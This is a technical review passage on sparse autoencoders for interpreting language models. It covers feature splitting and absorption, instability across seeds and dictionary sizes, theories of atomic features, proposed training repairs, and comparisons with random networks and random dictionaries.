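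Two papers presented in 2026 at ICML, a machine-learning conference, question whether the error is a good guide to when training has finished. The test is to train two dictionaries from different random starting points and compare their directions. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* applies it to a small transformer trained on arithmetic. The error stopped falling by the 20th pass through the data, but the two dictionaries kept becoming more alike for over a thousand passes. Their average similarity reached 0.73, which is 2.44 times the figure for random dictionaries. With enough training, dictionaries of different sizes for one layer of Pythia-410M reached 4.3 to 4.7 times the random figure. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that when compute is limited, the error can level off while the directions match hardly better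 than chance.

These papers give researchers a reason to train for longer and to compare several runs before interpreting anything. Longer training may not reduce the error, though, because in the arithmetic model the error levelled off long before the directions settled.

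## Features that split as the dictionary grows

Two dictionaries can reconstruct a layer about equally well and still contain quite different features. Some of the difference comes from dictionary size. In their one-layer model, Bricken and colleagues found a single feature for base64 text in one dictionary and three in a larger one: one for its letters, one for its digits and one for base64 that encodes ASCII characters. They called this feature splitting.

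Splitting can be harmless. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a dictionary for the small model Gemma 2 2B with one feature for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens that start with a capital "L". Someone who wants a single "starts with L" feature can combine the two. Splitting becomes a problem when a broad feature remains in the larger dictionary but no longer covers everything its label describes.

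### How a general feature develops gaps

Suppose a model represents "starts with S" along a direction s and "is the word *short*" along a direction w, with s and w perpendicular and of length 1. The relevant part of the activation is s for the token "snake" and s + w for "short".

A readable dictionary would have one feature for each direction. Both would be active on "short", and only the first on "snake". But another pair of features reconstructs the same activations:

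1. The general feature keeps s as its decoder direction, but its encoder direction becomes s − w. On "snake" it has strength s·(s − w) = 1. On "short" it has strength (s + w)·(s − w) = 1 − 1 = 0.
2. The specific feature keeps w as its encoder direction, but its decoder direction becomes s + w. It is inactive on "snake". On "short" it has strength 1 and supplies the whole activation by itself.

| Token | Activation | Strengths in the readable pair | Strengths in the other pair |
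|---|---|---|---|
| "snake" | s | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| "short" | s + w | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1 |

Both pairs reconstruct the input perfectly, so only the sparsity penalty distinguishes them. Let p₁₁ be the share of tokens with both concepts and p₁₀ the share with only "starts with S". The average total strength is 2p₁₁ + p₁₀ for the readable pair and p₁₁ + p₁₀ for the pair with the gap. If 1% of tokens are "short" and another 9% start with S, the totals are 0.11 and 0.10, so training favors the pair with the gap. Chanin and colleagues prove that the penalty falls steadily as the specific feature takes over more of s.

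The column s + w has length √2, but many autoencoders fix the length of each column at 1. The specific feature then needs a strength of √2 on "short", which raises the total to about 0.104, still below 0.11. TopK autoencoders don't penalize strengths, but their training similarly favors the second pair, because it uses only one of the k places on "short" and leaves another free for a different feature.

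Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption. The general feature's strongest examples still all start with S, so its label looks right, but the feature doesn't activate on "short". As with the combined feature for Arabic script and DNA, using one feature for two concepts lowers the penalty. Here, though, one concept implies the other. The word "short" always starts with S, so the autoencoder can merge the two directions without losing information.

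To test the argument, the researchers made artificial activations from four concepts, represented by directions at right angles in a 50-dimensional space. When the concepts occurred independently, an autoencoder with four features recovered all of them perfectly. When one concept occurred only together with another, more general one, the general concept's feature did not activate on inputs that contained the specific concept. Even when the specific concept occurred without the general one 5% of the time, the general feature's strength dropped from 1.00 to 0.67 on inputs with both. Everyday concepts are often nested (a spaniel is a dog, and a dog is an animal), so the conditions for absorption are probably common.

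### First letters in Gemma 2

Spelling suits this test because anyone can check which letter a word starts with. Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B a few worked examples followed by a prompt such as "dog has the first letter:", and recorded the residual stream at the word being spelled. They trained a linear probe for each letter, then searched Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of autoencoders for Gemma 2, for the feature whose encoder direction was closest to each probe's. They usually found one clear candidate, or a couple at most.

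These features varied widely in quality, and no autoencoder matched the probes. In the sparsest dictionaries, a letter's feature was rarely wrong when active but missed many words. In the least sparse, it caught more words but was also active on many wrong ones.

In one dictionary of about 16,000 features for layer 3, feature 6510 looks like a detector for an initial S. Its F1 score, which combines how often the feature is right when active with what share of S words it catches, is 0.81 out of 1. But it is inactive on "short", although the model can spell the word and the probe classifies it correctly. Feature 1085, which responds to variants of the word such as "short" and "SHORT", is active instead.

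The researchers then checked whether feature 1085 carries the information about the letter. Its direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the similarity for feature 6510. But it activates about five times as strongly on "short" as feature 6510 does on its own words, so it adds a similar amount of "starts with S" to the residual stream. Switching it off reduced the model's preference for the letter S far more than switching off any other feature. When the researchers removed the part of feature 1085 that lies along the probe's direction and repeated the test, the effect disappeared. This is strong evidence of absorption because it rules out the possibility that the feature affects spelling through something else about the word.

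To measure how common this is, they counted the words that the probe classified correctly but on which no feature for the letter activated and a single other feature, pointing partly along the probe's direction, had by far the largest effect. They found such cases in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones and their own for two other small models. The rate was higher in sparser dictionaries and in larger ones. The count is probably too low because it leaves out words on which several features share the effect or the general feature is active but weak. The method also stops at layer 17, because by then attention has moved the information about the letter to the end of the prompt.

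Absorption may be more or less common for other concepts than for first letters, which are unusually easy to check. For a concept like deception, nobody has a complete list of cases, so a gap would be much harder to notice. If a deception feature did not activate on one familiar kind of lie because that kind had its own feature, the feature's strongest examples would not reveal the gap.

A feature with gaps can still be readable in principle. A good description might be "starts with S, except for *short* and some other words with features of their own." But writing that description requires looking at other features too, and the exceptions differ from one dictionary to another.

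### New features and redundant ones

Bricken and colleagues had speculated that a large enough dictionary might contain a network's true features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this idea in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, where "atomic" means that no unit consists of smaller ones.

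"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" compares eight dictionaries trained on one layer of GPT-2 small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features. Its method, called stitching, adds a feature from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and measures the change in reconstruction error. If the error falls, the feature carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it rises, the smaller dictionary already represented that information, and the combined dictionary now adds it twice. Because testing every combination of features is infeasible, the paper counts a feature as new if its cosine similarity with every feature in the smaller dictionary is below 0.7. This threshold predicted the change in error fairly well.

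By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 features in the larger dictionary (43%) were new compared with the 768-feature dictionary. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure". On inputs where it is active, the smaller dictionary's error was 3.29, compared with 2.70 elsewhere. The larger dictionary's error rose about half as much, from 2.23 elsewhere to 2.52 on those inputs. The smaller dictionary was therefore incomplete, which fits the earlier evidence that missing concepts cause part of the reconstruction error.

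The redundant features can replace similar ones in the smaller dictionary. When the researchers swapped them in groups, the error fell on average and fewer features were active. Some of these groups show ordinary splitting, in which one broad feature becomes several narrow ones. But some features in the larger dictionary each resembled several features in the smaller one, which suggests that they combined existing concepts.

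Leask and colleagues illustrate this with colored shapes. If there are three colors and three shapes, a small dictionary can describe every combination with six features, two of which are active at a time. A larger dictionary can have nine features, one for each combination, such as "blue square", and use only one at a time, but it no longer has a feature for blue.

The researchers looked for such combinations by training a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of the 49,152 features in a GPT-2 dictionary, instead of on the model's activations. The second autoencoder had 2,304 features and rebuilt each direction from about four of them. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity, and words that start with a capital E. A feature for the Android operating system broke into mobile phones, operating systems, and Californian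 cities.

The parts seem meaningful. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, was given only the descriptions of a feature's parts and asked to pick that feature's description from five options. It was right for 73% of 1,000 randomly chosen features, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled features from a similarly sized dictionary trained directly on the language model being studied.

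This shows that the directions of many features in large dictionaries are not atomic, but it is weaker evidence about which units the network uses. The second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, and the remaining 45% could include whatever is specific to Einstein. A model that recalls facts about Einstein may need a direction for him that is distinct from the sum of "scientist" and "German". The second autoencoder also has its own dictionary size and sparsity penalty, so there is no more reason to consider its parts final than the features they came from.

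### Dictionaries from different random seeds

When two autoencoders differ in size, that could explain why their features differ. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders of the same size on one MLP layer of Pythia-160M, with the same text in the same order. The two differed only in the random seed, which sets an autoencoder's initial weights.

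The features in a dictionary have no natural order, so the researchers used an algorithm that pairs each feature in one dictionary with a different feature in the other and maximizes the pairs' average similarity. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases. Only 42% of the roughly 32,000 features were shared. For a dictionary of 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

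Even with nine seeds, about 35% of an average dictionary's features appeared in no other dictionary. Some of these were readable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 on an automated test of how well a description separates text that activates the feature from text that doesn't. Someone who trained only the second autoencoder would have had no reason to suspect that this feature existed. On average, though, features that appeared in more dictionaries had better descriptions.

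The low overlap is partly due to the settings. Overlap fell as the researchers gave the dictionaries more features or let more of them be active, and rose with longer training. Autoencoders with the older sparsity penalty had more overlap than TopK ones. Earlier studies of GPT-2, which used smaller dictionaries of the older type, had found more than 90% of features in common. But OpenAI used large TopK dictionaries for GPT-4, so the settings with low overlap aren't obscure. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activation space but not a complete list of what the model uses.

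Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, looked more closely at the features that fail to reappear. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2 and calculated how often each feature had a close match in the other dictionaries. The average was about 75%, but most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none.

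The unstable features have less effect on the model's output. They are active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones. To offset this difference, the researchers removed four unstable features for every stable one, but removing the stable ones still worsened both the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more. Unstable features also tend to concern the surface of the text. The word "substring" appears in 38.9% of the automatic descriptions of unstable features and 11.3% of those of stable features, while "phrase" appears in 4.1% of the unstable descriptions and 32.0% of the stable ones.

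A low share of matching features exaggerates the disagreement between runs, and geometry may add to the exaggeration. Suppose a model uses a plane to represent some family of rare word fragments, and one autoencoder covers the plane with three directions 120 degrees apart. Another run might find the same three directions turned by 60 degrees. The closest pairs would have a cosine similarity of 0.5, so by the usual threshold the two runs would share no features, even though both had found the same plane.

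Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence of this on a larger scale. The space that contains one run's unstable features also accounted well for another run's. However, by their measure of effective dimension, that space takes up 59% to 65% of the available dimensions, so two such spaces would overlap substantially anyway. The result suggests that the unstable features are not pure noise, but it doesn't identify small, well-defined groups that a person could label.

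### Known answers and a theory of atoms

None of these experiments can show whether a dictionary has found the true units. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) instead used artificial data with known units. Each activation had 64 coordinates and was the sum of a few directions from a fixed set of 256 random ones. Lionel Levine had specified the experiment in advance in a research agenda. The experiment varied the dictionary size, the sparsity penalty and the share of directions that occur only together with a more general one. It covered 165 combinations of these settings, with 20 random starts each.

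Plascencia trained 200 autoencoders on ten of these combinations with the prescribed method, then did all 3,300 runs in the full grid with a faster standard method. He counted a dictionary as successful if each of the 256 true directions had its own feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95. None succeeded, although a third of the runs in the full grid had only 128 features and so could not have. In the best combination, 4.6% of the directions had a match. Yet the 200 autoencoders trained with the prescribed method reconstructed their inputs nearly perfectly. Training one of the better cases for twice as long changed almost nothing.

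A dictionary can therefore have low error without having found the right units, even when right units exist. But these autoencoders failed in an unusual way, because their solutions were hardly sparse. In the 200 runs, features were active 10 to 28 times as often as the true directions, counting even minute activations. Plascencia tested only the original type of autoencoder, without later improvements such as TopK, and with about eight directions active at once in a 64-dimensional space. He doesn't claim that recovery is impossible. Chanin and colleagues' autoencoder recovered all four directions in a 50-dimensional space when the directions were independent.

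Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, give the most direct argument that unique units exist and that autoencoders can find them. They assume that every activation is a sum of a few directions, which they call atoms, from a fixed list. They also assume that each atom's strength can be worked out from the sum, and that the data contain enough variety in how atoms combine. From these assumptions they prove that no other dictionary can describe every activation exactly with fewer active features. A dictionary with fewer features in total could also describe every activation exactly, but only by sometimes using at least twice as many at once.

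They also prove that a dictionary too small to hold all the atoms still finds the most common ones, provided it has the right sparsity and a low enough error. This leads to a surprising prediction about splitting. Imagine that a model has atoms for "pet", "dog" and "cat":

- With room for one feature, the dictionary learns a blend that is active on all pets.
- With room for two, it learns "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", and no feature is active on all pets.
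- With room for three, it can learn all three atoms, and the general feature returns.

The researchers trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. They found the predicted pattern for some word beginnings. The figures below give the share of words in each group that activated the best feature for "starts with a":

| Dictionary size | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
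|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

The gap in the middle disappeared when they let the smaller dictionaries use as many active features as the largest. They infer that splitting may result mainly from too tight a limit on active features. This agrees with Chanin and colleagues' finding that sparser dictionaries have more absorption. It fits less well with Chanin and colleagues' finding that larger dictionaries also have more absorption, unless the dictionaries for Gemma were still in the middle range.

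About 70% of the features in the dictionaries of 4,096 had a match in every larger one. Between dictionaries trained on different collections of text, 26% to 59% of features matched. The directions from principal component analysis, a standard method that doesn't favor sparsity, mostly didn't match. This is good evidence that autoencoders find something more stable than the results on seeds suggest. But 70% of 4,096 is about 2,900 features, or 2% of the largest dictionary, and nobody yet knows how many of the others would have a match in a still larger one. Peng and colleagues tested only embedding models and suggest testing the residual stream next.

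Their theory also leaves some freedom in the features' exact directions when concepts are nested, though it still determines when each feature is active. If "dog" never occurs without "pet", one can add some of the dog feature's strength to the pet feature and subtract the matching amount of the pet direction from the dog direction. The sum stays the same, and so do the inputs on which each feature is active.

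### Concepts along a curve

The theory of atoms assumes that concepts are single directions, which seems wrong, or at least unnatural, for some concepts. Leask and colleagues cite earlier work on GPT-2 in which features for the days of the week together formed a circle.

Two coordinates describe any point on a circle, but a sparse autoencoder that may use only one feature at a time has to cover the circle with separate directions. With seven evenly spaced directions, each point is at most about 26 degrees from the nearest one, and the average squared error is about 6.5% of the squared length. With 14 directions, the average squared error is about 1.7%. A larger dictionary can always reduce the error by dividing the circle into smaller pieces. Each feature would then appear to have split into narrower ones, although there was never a fixed number of units to find. Turning all the directions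 by the same angle leaves the average error unchanged, so there is no reason to expect two training runs with different random seeds to learn the same directions.

Bhalla and colleagues (2026) make a related argument about curved shapes of this kind, which researchers call manifolds. Gerasimov and colleagues summarize the argument as saying that a concept with several dimensions can have many valid sets of features, and that researchers should expect different seeds to find different sets. In this view, the tiles are readable, but the natural unit is the whole shape.

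Peng and colleagues reply that curves don't require a different theory. A few ordinary features whose strengths rise and fall together can trace a curve, and the researchers found small sets of features that did so for dates and for colors. So a curve is compatible with atoms. Deciding between the accounts would require checking whether the same few features recur in dictionaries trained with different seeds and sizes, as atoms should, or move around the curve, as tiles would.

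### Three repairs and what they cost

Several research teams have tried to change the training so that general features keep their full range. Matryoshka autoencoders arrange the features in nested groups, each containing the previous one, and train every group to reconstruct the activations on its own. If "starts with S" is in the first group and "short" only in a later one, the first group's error rises when the general feature fails to fire on "short". Plascencia reports that Bussmann and colleagues, who developed the method for this purpose, found less absorption than in standard autoencoders on artificial data with a known hierarchy. The early features must work in the small groups as well as the full dictionary, and Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *C²R* that the method reconstructs activations less accurately as a result.

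Jin and colleagues propose changing the penalty instead. The usual penalty is calculated separately for each input, which is why it rewards the gap at "short". For each feature, theirs squares the feature's strengths across a batch of inputs, sums the squares and takes the square root. It then adds up the results for all the features.

Take 100 words that start with S, four of them "short", and let every concept have strength 1. With directions of length 1, the two penalties are as follows:

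| | Usual penalty | Penalty across the batch |
|---|---|---|
| Readable pair | 100 + 4 = 104 | √100 + √4 = 12 |
| Pair with a gap | 96 + 4√2 ≈ 101.7 | √96 + √8 ≈ 12.6 |

The usual penalty is lower for the pair with the gap, while the new penalty is lower for the readable pair. To avoid merging unrelated features, the researchers compare each feature only with its nearest neighbor and weight the penalty by the squared cosine similarity of the two features' directions. This weight is zero for the readable pair because its directions are at right angles.

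The method reportedly reduces both splitting and absorption without harming reconstruction. Its mathematical guarantee depends on how much stronger and more frequent the general concept is than the specific one. This condition held in 88.1% of the 4,555 absorption cases tested, and the others involved only slight absorption. However, the penalty discourages similar directions in general, so if a model stores related concepts close together, as it would along a curve, the repaired dictionary could describe it less faithfully.

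The instability across seeds has a simpler remedy. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from several runs, removed near duplicates and used the ones that recurred most often to initialize a new autoencoder of the original size. After brief further training, it explained almost as much variance as an ordinary autoencoder and did about as well on a standard set of interpretability tests. The main drawback is having to train several autoencoders to get one. Continued training also made some features less stable again, which suggests that less stable directions help with reconstruction.

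Pooling probably doesn't fix absorption. The gap at "short" lowers the loss regardless of the random seed, so many runs may learn it. A feature with the gap would then count as stable.

### Whether the units belong to the network

Some researchers hoped that autoencoders would let them list every feature in a model and then check, for example, that the model would never lie. Paulo and Belrose point out that this hope depends on there being a single, objective way to divide a network into features. They credit the observation to Lewis Smith's 2024 essay "The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong". Critics argue that if such a division existed and autoencoders found it, the features should not change with a new seed or a larger dictionary. Because the features do change, the critics conclude that they reflect the researcher's choices and are not the network's own.

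Changes in the features as the dictionary grows don't by themselves show that the network has no units to find. In Plascencia's data the true directions existed by construction, and the autoencoders missed nearly all of them. So features can vary because training is bad at finding units that do exist. The critics are right about the network itself only if competing dictionaries remain equally good after longer training, with enough features and a suitable limit on how many can be active. The evidence from embedding models counts against this for the most common features. The critics have a better case for concepts that lie along a curve, because any way of dividing the curve into features is arbitrary.

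Defenders can reply that several descriptions may all be accurate, as with maps at different scales. This reply is convincing for much of the splitting, since Leask and colleagues could swap groups of features between dictionaries of different sizes. A small dictionary without a feature for "make sure" is less complete but not necessarily wrong.

But the reply that larger dictionaries just give more detail works only if each description is accurate at its own level, and absorption violates this. A coarse description can leave out detail, but the label "starts with S" is false for a feature that doesn't activate on "short". Levels of detail also don't explain why two dictionaries of the same size differ. A defender has to say that both training runs describe the same space with different axes. In that case, the network contains the space, but the labels all belong to the axes, which are partly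 a matter of chance.

Many features have labels that hold up, so the claim that all units are opaque is still wrong, unless recovery means finding the one set of units that the network has. By that stricter standard, only the features that reappear across seeds and dictionary sizes are reasonable candidates so far. Certifying that a model never lies would require meeting that standard and having a complete list of features. A researcher who finds no feature for a certain kind of lie can't rule out that another seed or a larger dictionary would have produced one.

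## Random networks and random dictionaries as a control

A feature that reappears with every seed and dictionary size may reflect only patterns in the text, not what the model learned. A transformer starts by looking up a fixed vector for every token. Suppose these vectors are random. "Wednesday" then gets a meaningless vector, but the same one every time, so a sparse autoencoder can give it a feature. That feature would be active only on "Wednesday", and anyone could label it correctly, although the network has learned nothing.

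Running the same procedure on a network with random weights tests whether readable features depend on what the network learned. Randomizing part of the dictionary while keeping the trained network tests whether they depend on what the autoencoder learned.

### Transformers with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with four altered versions:

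- One has random numbers for all its weights, with the same mean and variance as each of the trained weight matrices.
- One is random in the same way but keeps the trained token vectors.
- One has the weights that the model had before its first training step.
- One keeps all the trained weights but receives a new random vector for every occurrence of a token, so "Wednesday" never looks the same twice.

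They expected the version with new vectors to fail, since it breaks the link between the text and the activations.

The researchers used TopK autoencoders with 32 active features per token and 64 features per residual stream dimension. They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder, and Llama 3.1 70B wrote a description of each feature. They then gave the same language model passages with some tokens marked, and it judged from the description whether the marked tokens activate the feature. The score is the chance that a correct marking gets a higher rating than a wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect description gives 1.

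In the largest model, the scores for the trained network and the three random ones overlapped, while the version with new vectors stayed near 0.5. The share of variance explained was also often similar. In the smallest models, the random networks scored lower, which agrees with Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that automated scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one. The gap narrowed as the models grew, which matters because people most want to understand large models.

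The scores did fall sharply in the later layers when Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders for Pythia-1B on only a million tokens. But when they used a tiny dictionary, with two features per dimension and four active at a time, the scores barely changed, even though the reconstruction was clearly worse. The score measures how well descriptions fit the features, regardless of what part of the network those features cover.

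### Why a random network has readable features

Heap and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that text already reaches the network as a sum of a few sparse parts, and random layers preserve this structure. Write the input as x = Dz, where z is a list of strengths that are mostly zero and the columns of D are directions. A layer that multiplies its input by a random matrix W produces

Wx = W(Dz) = (WD)z

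The strengths in z are unchanged, so they are just as sparse. Only the directions differ, and an autoencoder has to learn those anyway. Real layers also contain non-linear steps, so the researchers compressed three sparse quantities into two numbers and passed them through a small random network with a cut-off at zero. The output still looked like three sparse quantities in superposition.

The other explanation is that random networks make their inputs sparser. When the researchers fed Gaussian noise to a small random network, autoencoders could rebuild its output almost as sparsely as they rebuilt its output for superposed inputs. Ready-made word vectors also became easier to rebuild sparsely after a pass through a random network.

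The researchers leave open which explanation matters more, but one version of their experiment gives some evidence. It used the trained weights but gave each token a new vector every time it occurred, and its features were still unreadable. Even if a network creates some sparsity by itself, readable features seem to need tokens that keep the same vector each time they occur.

### Features for single tokens

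The features of trained and random networks differ in a way that the score misses. Heap and colleagues took the passages that activated a feature most and calculated how its activation was spread over different tokens:

H = −Σ pₜ ln pₜ

Here pₜ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token t. A feature that responds to only one token has an H of 0, and one that responds equally to eight has an H of ln 8, or about 2.1. In trained models H rose with depth, so features in later layers depended less on any single token. In the random models H was usually lower and did not rise in this way.

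In Pythia-6.9B before training, a feature in layer 12 activates on the word "trainers" in passages about tennis coaches, running shoes and equipment for medical training. In a randomized version that kept the trained token vectors, a feature in layer 28 activates on the letters "lat" in "latimes", "superlativeness" and the surname Dovlatov. Both features respond to the token regardless of its meaning. In the trained model, a feature in layer 8 activates on "Development" and "Authority" in the names of economic development bodies, which requires only slightly more context.

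Some of the automatic descriptions are poor even for such simple features. One feature in a random network is active on "Stark" in Starkville, Tony Stark and the name of a lighting company. The language model described it as responding to nouns for people or entities with authority over something, where a person would have written "the token *Stark*". The automated score may therefore understate how readable the features of a random network are.

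H has to be read together with the score, because a feature that responds to a jumble of tokens also has a high H. In the random networks, the more tokens a feature responded to, the worse its description tended to fit. The trained model also had features that responded to many tokens and still matched their descriptions. Heap and colleagues concede that some features of trained models clearly come from learned computation, and do not claim that autoencoders find nothing more in a trained network than in a random one. They first released the paper as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, and its later title is a narrower claim about the metrics.

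Heap and colleagues also cite earlier work on chess by Karvonen and colleagues, who found that autoencoders extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is unusual because its sparse patterns correspond to meaning. The difference may also arise because a list of chess moves doesn't state where each piece now stands, so a network has to compute it. A random network is probably a much harder control to beat when the input already states the concepts than when the network has to compute them.

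Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the comparison on GPT-2 and also got high scores for a random network. But its features did not reappear across seeds, so the researchers propose stability as an additional test. This instability is slightly puzzling if the features of random networks mostly stand for single tokens, because two runs should then find many of the same common tokens.

### Dictionaries with random directions

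Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, began with artificial data whose true features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation from about 20 of them. Then they gave four types of autoencoder 3,200 features and a target of 20 active at once.

When all the directions were equally common, three of the four types explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of them. One of the three, BatchTopK, matched only 3 of the 3,200 directions with a cosine similarity above 0.8. It applies the TopK limit to a batch of inputs instead of to each input. The fourth type, ordinary TopK, recovered 99.9% of the directions. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real text, all four types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the others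 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common.

Plascencia's experiment had already shown that low error does not guarantee the right directions. Korznikov and colleagues show that newer types of autoencoder can also fail this way, even with the correct dictionary size and sparsity. But their data may be harder than a real model's in one respect. When the autoencoder checks for one direction, the other active directions interfere. If the directions are random and have similar strengths, the typical interference is about the square root of the number of active directions divided by the number of dimensions. With 20 active directions in 100 dimensions, as in their data, that is about 0.45, against a signal of about 1. For 160 active features in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, it is about 0.26. Heap and colleagues used 512 directions in 256 dimensions with about five active, which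 gives 0.14, and their autoencoders recovered the directions almost perfectly at suitable settings. Korznikov and colleagues argue that realistic data would only be harder, because the directions in their own data occur independently. They may be right that independence makes the task easier, but their data also have more interference, which makes it harder.

For real activations, they trained autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B under three restrictions:

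- **Frozen decoder**: the features' directions stay at their random starting values, and only the encoder learns.
- **Soft-frozen decoder**: each direction may move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.
- **Frozen encoder**: the directions that decide what activates each feature stay random. Training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder.

The abstract reports that these baselines match ordinary autoencoders on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), on probing (0.69 against 0.72) and on causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). Each figure comes from whichever baseline did best on that test, so no single random dictionary achieved all three. For BatchTopK autoencoders on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the averages over three seeds were as follows:

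| | Variance explained | Probing with one feature | Probing with five | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

"Match" overstates the similarity. Across all the models and settings tested, ordinary autoencoders were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing with one feature and in 20 of 30 on editing. With three seeds per condition, the other comparisons are weak evidence of equality. Still, the gaps are smaller than one would expect if these tests mainly measured what the autoencoder had learned.

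In the interpretability test, GPT-4o-mini described a feature and then sorted 100 passages by whether they activate it, so guessing would score 0.5. The soft-frozen version of BatchTopK scored 0.88. With a frozen encoder, where what activates a feature is closest to random, about 30% of features scored above 0.7. That is more than one might expect, but the frozen encoder still did far worse.

### How random the soft-frozen dictionary is

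The soft-frozen dictionary, which gives the most striking results, can still learn. Each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, which lets it turn by up to 37 degrees. In 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.02 with any given concept's direction. Turning it 37 degrees towards the concept raises the similarity to about 0.6. The encoder is unrestricted, so it can learn to detect the concept in the ordinary way.

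Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of at least one feature meeting the same 0.8 similarity threshold for a given concept's direction is below 1 in 10³¹⁵. This rules out features that point almost exactly at the concept, but the features could still have learned something about it, because a similarity of 0.6 may be enough for readable features and useful edits.

A tighter restriction answers part of this objection. When they required each direction to keep a similarity of 0.95 to its random starting point, it could reach a similarity of only about 0.31 with a concept. Variance explained fell from 0.79 to 0.69, but the probing score fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68. An ordinary autoencoder also reached most of its final accuracy in the first 5% of training, while most of its directions were still close to their random starting points. They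 suspect that much of an autoencoder's performance comes from choosing well among nearly random directions, but they don't claim to have confirmed this.

A separate problem is that the editing test barely distinguishes working autoencoders from broken ones at layer 16 of Llama 3 8B. The test starts from a statement such as "Paris is in France" and copies selected feature strengths from a text about Tokyo. It then checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan and whether it still says people in Paris speak French, and averages the two results. An edit that changed nothing would fail the first check and pass the second, for a score of about 0.5. Ordinary autoencoders scored about 0.53, while a frozen dictionary that explained none of the variance and performed at chance on probing scored 0.485. Close scores at this layer are therefore weak evidence that two dictionaries work equally well.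 The results from layer 12 of Gemma are more informative.

Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a critique of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not a verdict against the method.

### Evidence from the model's weights

Readability scores are based on the text that activates a feature. Steering experiments instead test how a single feature affects the rest of the model. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) infer this effect from the weights, without any text, for every feature in public dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B.

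Their first test concerns output tokens. They multiply a feature's direction by the matrix that turns the residual stream into predictions, to score every token in the vocabulary. One feature in Gemma 2 9B, for example, promotes "freezer", "ice", "chilled" and "coldest". A feature passes if its top ten tokens have similar spellings and similar vectors, and if its effect is concentrated on a few tokens. On average across layers, 24% of features pass in Gemma 2 2B, 26% in Gemma 2 9B and 21% in Llama.

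These shares depend on the cut-offs. Liu and Deng set each cut-off at the median for one layer, so at most half the features in that layer could pass. With cut-offs at the 25th percentile, the average for Gemma 2 9B is about 50%, and at the 75th it is 10%. The shares are useful for comparing layers, but they don't measure how many features are meaningful. A feature that fails may also have a meaningful role unrelated to particular tokens.

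In their second test, they calculate which other features the next layer's attention would pick out if a given feature were active. They call a feature a query specialist if, in at least one attention head, more than 95% of its attention goes to just ten other features. The share of features that qualify is 54% in Gemma 2 9B, 40% in Gemma 2 2B, and 10% in Llama.

Dictionary size may account for part of this difference, since Llama's dictionaries have 32,768 features and Gemma's have 16,384. In the calculation, every feature competes with the whole dictionary for attention, so it is harder to stand out in a larger one. In a real run, only the few active features would compete. Liu and Deng also suggest that a larger dictionary splits one role among several features. If a direction x splits into αx and (1 − α)x, each part has a proportionally smaller attention score. However, their derivation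 omits the normalization used in the experiment, which removes differences in length. Two shorter copies of x would therefore keep the full score, and splitting would lower it only if the new features pointed in different directions. The two Gemma models also differ by 14 percentage points despite having dictionaries of the same size, so size is not the only influence. Measuring its effect would require varying dictionary size on a single model, which this experiment did not do.

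Liu and Deng then switched features off in the running model. Removing a feature that had passed the token test typically changed the score of its top token by 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer. Removing a feature that had failed the test, from the same dictionary, changed the score by 0.02 to 0.13. At the median, removing a query specialist changed the next layer's attention at least 43 times as much as removing its partner.

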